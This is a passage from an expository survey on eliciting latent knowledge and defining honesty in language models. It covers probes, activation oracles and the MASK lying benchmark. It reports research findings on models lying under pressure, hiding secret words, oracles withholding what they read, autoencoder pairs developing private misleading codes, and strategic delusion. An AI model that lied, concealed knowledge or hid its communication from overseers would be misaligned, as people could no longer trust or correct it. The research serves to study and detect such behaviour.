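So feedback on answers can't guarantee honesty even from an agent with none of the shortcomings real models have. Some of those shortcomings might help, since a model too weak to predict the evaluator's mistakes can't learn to repeat them. But the shortcomings also make it unclear what a correct report would be.

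A language model reading the note that gives a safe's code as a prime factor may be unsure of the code at first but certain after some written steps. If it misreads a digit, it will work out the code from the wrong number. And if the question is about something that has no counterpart in its model of the world, it has no value to report. Friedl and colleagues leave this case to future work.

### What "latent" can mean

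The word "latent" covers three things that coincide for the ideal agent but not for a language model.

| What is latent | Example in the vault |
|---|---|
| Information carried by the model's internal state | The sensor readings together imply that the diamond is gone, but the model would never manage to combine them |
| What the model could work out within a given budget | It would conclude that the diamond is gone if it had a thousand tokens to reason |
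| What the model already represents and uses | It represents the picture in front of the camera, and uses this to predict the video |

Christiano and colleagues are concerned with the last row. They count a training method as a failure only if the model clearly knows better than it answers, for instance because it correctly predicts the consequences of an event while denying that the event happened. Asking for everything in the first row would be hopeless, because that can include the contents of encrypted messages. Letting the model reason before it answers may be enough to get at the second row.

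*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to measure how much reasoning helps models recall simple facts. A model *encodes* a fact if it can usually supply it when given the passage that leads up to it. It *knows* the fact only if it can usually answer each of four questions about it, two of which ask for the fact in reverse. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts, but could not recall 25–33% of them without reasoning. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models encoded but did not know directly.

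The models were worse at answering reversed questions, but no worse at picking the right answers to them from a list. This supports the view that the reversal curse is partly a failure of retrieval.

### Answers a model ranks first but never gives

The same distinction between recognising and producing an answer is central to the most careful study of hidden knowledge, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*. They define knowledge by how well a model ranks possible answers. Let S(q, a) be a score for answer a to question q, computed from the model in some way. The model's knowledge of the answer, according to that score, is the share of pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which the correct one scores higher:

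knowledge = (pairs with S(q, correct) > S(q, incorrect)) / (all pairs)

The full definition averages this over every wording of the question, but the experiment used one wording. A value of 1 means every correct answer outranks every incorrect one.

*External* scores use only the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens. Gekhman and colleagues tested three: the probability that the model generates the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that it replies "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. An *internal* score can use the model's activations. Gekhman and colleagues used a linear probe, trained on other questions, that reads the activations after the model has processed the question and a proposed answer. A model has *hidden knowledge* if an internal score reveals more knowledge than any external one.

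One of their questions was which company produces the Volvo B58, which is a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B gave these scores:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | About 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | About 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
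| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | About 0 | About 0 | 0.002 |

Pairing each of two correct answers with each of four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. The probability of generating the answer ranks three of them correctly, the probability of "True" ranks five, and the probe ranks all eight. The model's knowledge of the answer is therefore 0.375, 0.625 or 1, depending on which score is used.

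Gekhman and colleagues tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers, used another language model to mark them, and added the correct answer if it was missing. The probe's internal score was higher than the best external score for every model and every type of question. It was 40% higher on average, so an external score of 0.5 would correspond to an internal score of 0.7. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama 3 8B.

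For 7.2% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one, but none of the 1,000 sampled answers was correct. This limits how much accuracy can improve by sampling many answers and using the probe to choose one. That method raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%, but accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates.

The probe compares answers to the same question, so it can't succeed merely by recognising which questions are hard, which is a real risk for probes that predict whether a model will answer correctly. In *Knowing Without Naming* (2026), five other models' failures on a question predicted a model's own failure better than a probe of its activations did. Given one question the model failed and one it didn't, the other models' failures identified the failed question 86–93% of the time, compared with 58–72% for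 the probe. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) looked only at questions on which models disagree and found that a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none in mathematics.

But the definition of hidden knowledge requires the internal score to beat every external one, and Gekhman and colleagues tried only three. Calderon and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, now suggest that the right prompt might bring out much of what seemed accessible only through activations. The probe also has an advantage, because it is used after the model has been shown the correct answer, which the model doesn't have when it answers by itself. Seeing "Volvo Buses" may lead the model to a connection it never makes from the question alone. So the study shows what a model and a probe can establish together once they have a list of candidates, but not that the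 model represents the right answer while it is writing "BMW".

### Reading answers from activations

Gekhman and colleagues needed labelled answers to train their probe, but nobody can supply labels for latent knowledge. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a method that works without labels. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The method pairs each claim with "Yes" and then with "No", and records the activations for both. It then searches for a direction in the activations along which the two versions get confident and opposite values. Truth should have this pattern, since a claim and its denial can't both be true.

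Unfortunately, other properties besides truth also fit this pattern. For example, a character in the prompt who agrees with a claim disagrees with its denial. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023 that the method may find the character's opinion instead of the truth. "What a person would believe" fits the pattern too, so a probe trained this way could be a human simulator.

Canavan and colleagues tested a wider range of methods, including probes trained on easy questions with known answers, which is close to the training Christiano and colleagues started from. In mathematics problems, they added a character who agreed with one of the proposed solutions, or changed a solution's punctuation or tense. Most methods sorted politicians' statements by political leaning, even when the model was prompted about accuracy. No method was reliable when another property was more prominent in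 the model than truth. Combining several probes, or adding easy labelled questions to an unsupervised method, helped only partly.

An experimenter can get around the missing labels by building a model whose hidden knowledge she already knows. Alex Mallen and colleagues trained "quirky" models to answer falsely in some contexts. According to the summary in *Split Personality Training* (2026), linear probes recovered the correct answers from the models' activations even when their output was wrong. These models had learned to give the right answers in other contexts, so there was good reason to think they could still compute them. A probe may do worse when a model is mistaken. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found that a model giving a false answer because of a strong association uses much the same internal steps as when it recalls a fact. Its activations then mainly indicate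 that it is recalling something, whether or not the result is true.

Unlike a probe, which answers only the question it was trained on, an *activation oracle* can take any question. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of language models to accept activations from the original model as part of their input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. They tested these oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep a secret. In one test, the models gave hints about a word but never said it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations.

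In another test, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on the tastes of 100 invented people. They gave a model only the sentence "My name is Maria Silva" and asked the oracle for her favourite food. With the open models, the oracles answered about 14% of such questions correctly, while the models themselves answered over 80% correctly when asked directly. This is probably because the facts are in the weights, and a model that reads only a name may not retrieve them all. Asking the model is still the better method when it has no reason to hide what it knows.

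Karvonen and colleagues warn that oracles often guess wrongly and are not trained to express doubt. It is also hard to tell where an oracle's correct answers come from. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) notes that an oracle may reconstruct the prompt from the activations and could then work out the answer itself. Its report would then reflect information that the activations carry, even if the original model never used it.

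An oracle can also fail to report what it has read. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained models to hide a word such as "leaf" or "moon", and then trained an oracle on each model's activations. One might expect an oracle trained on the "leaf" model to become especially good at finding "leaf". For models that gave helpful hints and had been trained only on this game, the reverse happened:

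| Oracle trained on | Hidden word named correctly |
|---|---|
| The original model, with no secret | 94% |
| A model with a different secret | 71% |
| A model with the same secret | 35% |

The effect was much smaller for models that refused to give hints. Linear probes could still find the word inside the oracle, so the oracle had received the information but left it out of its answer. The original problem recurs because an oracle is itself a reporter trained on questions with known answers.

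### Telling the model who is judging

An alternative to reading activations is to try to get a model that imitates its evaluator to imitate a better one. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026), each training prompt describes the evaluator behind the feedback. After training, the prompt instead describes an ideal evaluator who can't be fooled. If the model has learned to give each evaluator the answer they would reward, it should now tell the truth, because that is what the ideal evaluator would reward.

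In one experiment, a model judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was right. The prompt stated how easily the evaluator was swayed, as a number s between 0.5 and 1.5. When the user was wrong, saying so scored 1 point and agreeing scored s, so agreeing scored higher whenever s was above 1. When the prompt after training described an evaluator who could not be swayed, the rate of wrongly agreeing with the user was 21.6%, compared with 47.9% for models trained on the same rewards without the descriptions. Accuracy rose from 51.5% to 73.8%. But these are averages over nine training runs, and in three of them the model kept agreeing with users.

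Anyone can check a one-digit sum, so this did not test latent knowledge. The training also included evaluators who rewarded the truth, with s below 1. No such evaluator exists for the hidden theft in the vault, so training never includes the description of an ideal evaluator, and Theorem 5.2 still applies. Until it is given that description, a model that has learned "answer as an infallible judge would" may behave identically to one that has learned "answer as a very careful person would".

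### When the questioner lacks the concept

All these methods assume that the question means something in the model's terms. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor that records what is at every position (x, y, z), while a person distinguishes only whether a diamond is "in the vault", "in a robber's bag" or "out of the country". Translating is easy here because the reporter can find the diamond's position and look up which description fits. This is like the projections of Heifetz and colleagues, which map each state of a richer space to a state of a poorer one. The person is unaware of the exact coordinates, but her question doesn't depend on them.

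Suppose the thief's plan exploits a property of transistors that no human has discovered. The questioner can't ask about it, because she has never thought of it. She can still ask whether the diamond is in the vault, and a direct translator would answer no. Like the family doctor who consults a specialist, she can also suspect that she is missing something and ask whether anything has happened that she would want to know about. But to train a model on that question, she would have to judge its answers, including those that involve physics she doesn't understand.

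The problem is worse if the model has no counterpart to the questioner's concept. Christiano and colleagues suggest that an AI system might predict the course of a society from principles that never mention what individual people believe or want. Such a system could predict what Ann will say without having a variable for what she thinks. Correctly translating its variables into what Ann thinks might then require an extremely complicated function. If the reporter can't learn that function, predicting what a person would answer is the easier alternative.

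Sometimes the model can't tell which concept the questioner has in mind. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) includes a deliberately impossible test, in which the "better" of two poems is always the one that mentions the sun. The model wasn't told this and did no better than chance at picking the better poem, although it could surely have found the word "sun" if asked to.

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) considers an agent that replaces its model of the world and has to carry its goals over to the new one. The paper's translation maps each state of one model to a probability distribution over the states of the other. A good translation should let either model simulate the other, which gives one way to test it. If you translate a state into the second model, predict an action's effect there and translate the result back, you should get the same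 prediction as you would using the first model directly.

Suppose a reporter translates "a picture in front of an empty pedestal" as "the diamond is in the vault". If the action is "walk in and pick up the diamond", the human model predicts a diamond in the hand, while the AI's model predicts an empty hand. Comparing these predictions exposes the bad translation, but only if someone thinks of an action whose results differ. *Natural Latents* (2025) is an attempt to guarantee translation in advance. It proves that two agents who make the same predictions about what they observe can translate between their concepts if those concepts meet certain conditions.

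Translating back and forth is not a sufficient test if both directions are learned together. In a *natural-language autoencoder*, one model describes activations in words and another reconstructs the activations from the description. If the reconstruction is close, the description must contain the relevant information. But in controlled experiments where the truth was known, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that such pairs consistently developed private codes. The descriptions contained false statements that the second model used to reconstruct the activations but that would have misled a human reader.

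## How can honesty be defined when knowledge does not form a partition?

Honesty is simple to define when knowledge forms a partition. Suppose someone asks an agent whether an event E has happened, and her rule is to say only what she knows. She answers "yes" at the states in K(E), "no" at the states in K(¬E), and "I don't know" everywhere else. Because a partition satisfies both positive and negative introspection, she always knows which answer her rule requires.

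The ozone agent can't follow this rule. When the ozone is intact, she doesn't know whether it is disintegrating, and she doesn't know that she doesn't know, so she doesn't know any of the three answers to be true.

Most definitions of honesty for AI systems require belief rather than knowledge. That requirement is easier to meet, but it still depends on there being a fact about what the system believes.

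### Truthful, honest and undeluded

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, define three properties of an AI system. Each must hold for every statement S.

| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Truthful | If the system states S, then S is true |
| Honest | If the system states S, then it believes S |
| Undeluded | If the system believes S, then S is true |

An honest system is truthful if it is undeluded and makes honest mistakes if it is deluded. A silent system without beliefs is honest, undeluded, and truthful, so Evans and colleagues add that developers should make systems more likely to state the truth when asked.

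"Truthful AI" (Evans et al., 2021) recommends truthfulness rather than honesty as the public standard, partly because nobody has a reliable way to find out what an arbitrary AI system believes. It also raises the concern of *strategic delusion*, in which a system that gains from saying something false satisfies a rule of honesty by coming to believe it.

Since no system can be right about everything, "Truthful AI" proposes a standard of avoiding *negligent falsehoods*. These are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false, where an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. The test depends on what information the system had and what contemporary AI can do, but not on why the system made the statement.

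### The most probable answer

Friedl and colleagues define both terms for questions about the value of a variable Y. An answer is truthful if it is the actual value of Y. Their Definition 6 says when it is honest. If an agent has observed o, the answer y is honest if

Pr(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr(Y = y′ | o) for every possible value y′

where Pr is the agent's own probability. A football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time is honest when he repeats their call, even on the occasion when they are wrong. A referee who wrongly thinks that his linesmen have taken bribes is also honest when he overrules a correct call.

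The first of these referees differs from a truthful one because it lacks information, and the second because it has a bad model of the world. By Theorem 4.1, honest and truthful answers coincide when neither problem arises. The agent must be *in a position to correctly guess* Y, which means that whatever it observes, one value is the most probable and is almost always the true one. Friedl and colleagues prove that this value must then have an objective probability of 1. In partition terms, ignoring states with zero probability, Y has the same value throughout each of the agent's cells. In the vault example, the camera and the weight sensor put the agent in this position.

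The rest of the proof concerns capability. Let δ be the largest expected reward the agent loses, under any distribution, compared with the best policy. Richens and Everitt's theorem implies that the agent's probabilities differ from the objective ones by at most Cδ for some constant C. The true value has an objective probability of 1, so the agent gives it at least 1 − Cδ. When Cδ is below 1/2, the agent gives the true value more than half the probability, so its best guess is always right. The result has the same restrictions as Theorem 5.1.

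### Deception

An agent can deceive without saying anything false. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, use a definition that Ward and others had developed for games. In these games, an agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition was true, and would have acted differently had it observed that it was false. S deceives T about a proposition if

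1. S intentionally causes T's decision,
2. T believes the proposition and it is false, and
3. S does not believe it.

In their example, a player is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only she knows which. She defends or retreats, and her opponent then decides whether to attack. He wants to attack only a weak player. She gains 2 if he doesn't attack, and 1 for the move that suits her (defending if strong, retreating if weak). In equilibrium he attacks only if she retreats, so she always defends. When she is weak, defending earns her 2 instead of 1. It also deceives him, because he acts as though he had seen that she was strong.

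The third condition requires only that the deceiver lack the belief, not that she believe the opposite. This matters in the example because the weak player, who would also defend if she were strong, doesn't count as believing that she is weak. An agent that hides a fact perfectly acts the same whether or not the fact is true, so a purely behavioural test can't attribute the belief to it.

### Comparing what a model says under pressure

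Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define lying as making a statement S that differs from one's belief, intending someone to believe S. They wrote 1,500 prompts that push a model towards a falsehood, for instance by giving it a role in which the truth is inconvenient. In separate conversations, they ask about the same fact neutrally three times, and for yes-or-no questions they add two related questions. If the answers agree, the researchers treat them as the model's belief. The honesty score is 1 − P(lie).

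Of ten prominent models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least, on 27% of the examples, and Grok 2 lied most, on 63%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation were more accurate but lied more often. Scores have since risen, and the best on the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *MASK*, which uses 500 unpublished examples, is 96%. Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning has 95%, while the November 2024 version of GPT-4o has 60%. In the 2026 blog post *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, most of the seven newer models tested fit the original trend, but two were much more honest than it predicts.

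Ren and colleagues chose scenarios in which an intent to mislead would be plausible, but did not test for intent. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a test that could be used for this. Under this test, a model intends an outcome if it changes its response once the outcome is certain to happen anyway. For example, if a model tells someone with a heart attack to call an ambulance, but recommends aspirin when the person adds that an ambulance is already on its way, then it intended the person to make the call.

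### Five difficult cases

The definitions give the same result for an ideal agent that tells a deliberate lie, but different results when the agent's knowledge has the defects described in earlier sections.

| Case | Honest if believed (Evans and colleagues) | Honest if most probable (Friedl and colleagues) | Same answer under pressure (Ren and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No concept of what the question is about | Dishonest, even if the model hides nothing | No verdict | Honest, if the model repeats its guess |
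| Knowledge with blurred edges | Allows a range but not an exact value | Allows several exact values | May find no belief, so nothing is a lie |
| Conclusion not yet drawn | Depends on what counts as belief | Treats a failure to calculate as dishonest | Depends on the time allowed for reasoning |
| Answer changes with the wording | Depends on which answer is the belief | Allows contradictory answers, or gives no verdict | Finds no belief, so nothing is a lie |
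| Unnoticed ignorance | Honest, if the model believes its guess | Honest, however improbable the guess | Honest, if the model repeats its guess |

A model may have no concept of what it is asked about. Suppose doctors identify a new disease after a model's training data ends. A doctor asks the model whether her patient has the disease, and it replies, "No, her symptoms don't fit." She asks which symptoms it would expect, and it makes up a list. Definition 6 doesn't apply, because the model has no variable for the disease and so no probabilities for that variable's values. A MASK-style test would count a model that always answers "no" as believing that answer, unless the related questions exposed a contradiction.

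The model could have answered honestly that it didn't recognise the name, like the doctor of the 1940s who heard the word "AIDS". But that answer was available only because the question contained the name. If the question had been only what might be wrong with the patient, the model could have listed every disease it knew of and sincerely called the list complete.

When a distant thermometer reads 5 degrees, the agent looking at it considers 4, 5 and 6 possible. If she finds them equally probable, each is an honest answer under Definition 6, although by her own estimate each has a two-thirds chance of being wrong. The definition doesn't cover "about 5", the kind of message that Xiao's result supports, because "about 5" is not a value of the variable.

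A rule of stating only what she knows is better here, because it forbids "5" and permits "between 4 and 6". But if she says "between 4 and 6", she can't tell whether she is following the rule, because she doesn't know that she knows it.

A test based on repeated answers can instead miss lies. If a model answers "4", "5" and "6" to the same neutral question, and the tester treats these as different answers, the model counts as having no stable belief. It could then say "20" under pressure without the tester counting this as a lie, even though it had already ruled out 20.

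A model can answer wrongly because it has not yet drawn a conclusion from information it has. Suppose a user shows a model a note that reads "The code is the larger prime factor of 8,633" and asks it to give the code immediately. The model answers "89". When the user tells it to take its time, it divides 8,633 by 89, gets 97, and corrects itself.

Under Definition 6, the first answer was dishonest, even though it looks like a slip. Given the note, any agent that makes full use of its information is certain of 97, and Friedl and colleagues assume that all agents do make full use of their information. They mention that one agent might have more computing power than another, but set this possibility aside.

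Whether a MASK-style test counts an answer as a lie depends on how the test is set up. If the tester lets the model reason when asking neutrally but demands an immediate answer under pressure, a mistake the model makes because it couldn't reason first counts as a lie. In about 27% of the examples, the test skips the neutral questions, and the prompt supplies the relevant facts. The scoring then assumes that the model believes those facts, which is reasonable for a fact that the prompt states outright, but not for one that the model would have to derive.

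The model discussed earlier gives probabilities that change with the wording. It gives "the claim is supported" a probability of 0.7 and, in another conversation, gives "the claim is not supported" 0.6. If Definition 6 uses the probabilities behind each answer, the model may honestly assert both. If it uses one set of probabilities for both answers, someone first has to decide which set is the model's own.

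Evans and colleagues describe a similar problem for organisations. A company's spokesperson may sincerely say something that her colleagues know is false. The company has then misled the public, although nobody said anything they didn't believe. Evans and colleagues expect the same difficulty with networks of AI systems, which is another reason they prefer to judge whether the statement is true.

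Under Definition 6, the answer a model considers most probable is the honest one, whether its probability is 3% or 99%. Suppose a user asks where a minor politician was born, and the model gives Leeds a probability of 3% and each of 97 other towns 1%. "Leeds" is then the honest answer, although by the model's own estimate it is 97% likely to be wrong.

Requiring belief would rule out this guess, since hardly anyone would say that the model believes an answer it gives a probability of 3%. But suppose the model has no signal of its ignorance and gives Leeds a probability of 95%. It then believes what it says, so it is honest under every definition in the table. The answer could violate only the standard against negligent falsehoods, and only if a contemporary system could have recognised the risk.

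### Fixing a budget and comparing wordings

The slip about the safe suggests defining honesty relative to a reasoning budget b. A model is honest within b if it states only what it would conclude within that budget. The answer "89" can then be honest if given immediately but dishonest after a thousand tokens of reasoning. Comparisons between two answers have to use the same budget for both.

This repair creates a loophole, because a model that benefits from not knowing something could stop reasoning early. Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026) discuss an extreme version in *Honesty and Its Limits*. A detective wants to infiltrate a flat-earth society that uses a lie detector, so he takes a pill that makes him believe for one evening that the earth is flat. His statement at the meeting is honest on its own, but the plan to deceive that it serves is dishonest. Similarly, one would have to judge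 a model's decision to stop reasoning along with the answer it then gives.

When a model's answers vary with the wording of the question, the usual fix is to attribute a belief to the model only where its answers are stable. Ward and colleagues treat belief as a pattern of behaviour over a range of inputs, which a model can show more or less consistently. One of their tests checks whether a model that accepts "birds have wings" and "a blackbird is a bird" also accepts "blackbirds have wings".

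The difficulty is what to do with the unstable cases. Ren and colleagues count them as "not a lie", so a model can improve its score by being inconsistent. Scale Labs acknowledge this and report that 25–35% of responses are evasive or come from models without a clear belief. An alternative is *normalized honesty*, which leaves out the cases without an identifiable belief. The two measures can rank models differently, as in this invented example with 100 questions:

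| | Clear beliefs | Lies | Honesty | Normalized honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 25 | 75% | 50% |
| Model B | 100 | 30 | 70% | 70% |

Model A scores better on honesty only because it has fewer beliefs to contradict. Ren and colleagues found that larger models pass the consistency checks more often, which gives them more opportunities to lie and may explain part of the trend with size. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a coding model from Meta, gives both measures. That model and most others in the comparison scored around 45% on honesty, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 88.3%.

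The strictness of the consistency check is also a choice. According to *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a widely used implementation was stricter than the original until its maintainers corrected it.

### Reporting confidence

The answer "Leeds" would do no harm if it came with its probability of 3%. Friedl and colleagues list four ways to understand a question about a variable. The questioner may want to know

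- whether there is a value that the agent believes to be the right one,
- how probable the agent considers some or all of the values,
- what average value the agent expects, or
- what the agent's best guess is.

Definition 6 fits only the last. An honest answer to the second question would be the agent's actual probabilities.

There is a standard way to reward such reports. Suppose a forecaster reports a probability x, and receives 1 − (1 − x)² if the event happens and 1 − x² if it doesn't. If her real probability is p, her expected reward is

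p(1 − (1 − x)²) + (1 − p)(1 − x²)

The derivative with respect to x is 2(p − x), so she does best by reporting x = p. Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that such payments would work on a language model, since it can't receive money and may not care about it. Developers could use the formula as a training reward instead, but not for latent knowledge.

People often want a plain answer rather than a probability. A simple rule is to assert the most probable value if its probability is high enough, and otherwise say "I don't know". Nejati-Mehr and colleagues argue that what counts as high enough depends on the listener. In their example, Norma has read the weather report and believes it won't rain. She can say so to someone deciding whether to take an umbrella on a short walk, but she shouldn't say it without qualification to Bob, who is planning a hike that would be dangerous in the rain.

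As with the bets on a patient's illness, the threshold depends on how the possible loss compares with the possible gain. Suppose Norma is 95% sure it will stay dry. If the loss from a soaking on the walk would be four times the gain from leaving the umbrella at home, the threshold is 0.8 and she can answer plainly. If Bob's loss from rain on the hike would be 99 times his gain from going, the threshold is 0.99, and she should tell him how sure she is.

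Permitting "I don't know" also lets a model conceal what it knows. Under the definition of Evans and colleagues, a model that knows the answer and says "I don't know" is dishonest, because it doesn't believe what it says about itself. MASK counts such a reply as an evasion, which doesn't lower the model's score. The option also doesn't help a model that assigns a 95% probability to Leeds, because it is too confident to use it.

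### A duty to inquire

A model that doesn't notice its ignorance about one politician may still have evidence that it is often wrong about minor politicians. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues define honesty in a way that makes such evidence relevant. On their account, an act is honest towards someone to the extent that it gives that person objective reasons to trust the agent to cooperate. In conversation, this means following the rules that the philosopher Paul Grice set out in 1975, including the rule against saying anything for which one lacks adequate evidence. They add a rule called *Consideration*, which forbids asserting something if one has reason to believe that the listener, given the stakes and one's evidence, would not rely on it.

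In the example given for this rule, Suze's friend asks her whether his music is good enough to show to a producer. She wants him to be happy, and without realising it she notices only the music's strengths. She sincerely believes that it is great. But she knows that she sometimes flatters people without being able to tell, so she isn't fully honest if she simply says what she believes. The rule covers this case, which the other definitions miss, because it doesn't require Suze to know that she is wrong on this occasion, only that she is often wrong in such judgements. A model could likewise check a source or add a warning when it gets a type of question that it often answers wrongly.

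On this account, strategic delusion and negligent falsehoods are both dishonest, so Nejati-Mehr and colleagues think Evans and colleagues' objections apply only to a thin notion of honesty. Their richer notion also covers misleading truths. For example, when pursuers asked Saint Athanasius where Athanasius was, he replied "Not far away" and rowed on. His answer was true and he believed it, but he withheld the information they needed.

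The drawback is that one has to know what a conversation is for. A therapist who keeps her opinions to herself is not being dishonest, because stating them wouldn't serve the purpose of the session. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues point out that nobody has settled which social role an AI system occupies, so it is unclear how much it should do for its listener. In the safe example, a few divisions seem a reasonable amount of work. For a medical question, the same model might be obliged to search at length or refer the user to a doctor.

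Nejati-Mehr and colleagues also hold that honesty applies only to something that it makes sense to treat as a person, because only a person can betray trust. They recommend speaking of reliability instead when developers intend a system as a mere tool. Anthropic describes its models in personal terms, and its published constitution calls honesty "a core aspect of our vision for Claude's ethical character". The standard of avoiding negligent falsehoods works for both kinds of system, since it doesn't mention beliefs or trust.

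### Keeping the simple definition

Each repair requires someone to choose a budget, a set of wordings, a threshold or a purpose, and a developer could choose whatever makes its model look best. Definition 6 needs none of these choices and is precise enough to prove theorems about. Some of these theorems extend to agents with a poor understanding of the world. For example, if an infallible judge rewards true answers, an agent that wants the reward does best by giving the answer it considers most probable, even when that answer is wrong. The impossibility theorems rely on the same idealisation.

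The idealisation causes problems when an evaluator applies it to a real model. She sees only that two answers differ, and the cause could be a lie, an unfinished calculation, a change of wording or an unstable guess. The right response depends on the cause. More time to reason would correct the slip about the safe, but might only help a liar to lie better. Even when two answers agree, the model may have repeated a groundless guess.

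For MASK this drawback is probably modest, because most of its questions concern simple facts. Ren and colleagues also removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether it had lied. Its replies matched the benchmark's verdict in 84% of the cases that were clearly honest or dishonest, so most of the lies they counted were probably not slips. The drawback is greater for questions at the limit of a model's ability, where its conclusions depend on how long it reasons and how the question is worded. For these questions, the evaluator needs a neutral control prompt with the same reasoning budget and nearly the same wording as the pressured one, along with a request for the model's confidence. If the answer still changes only when the pressure is added, she has much better grounds for calling the changed answer a lie.
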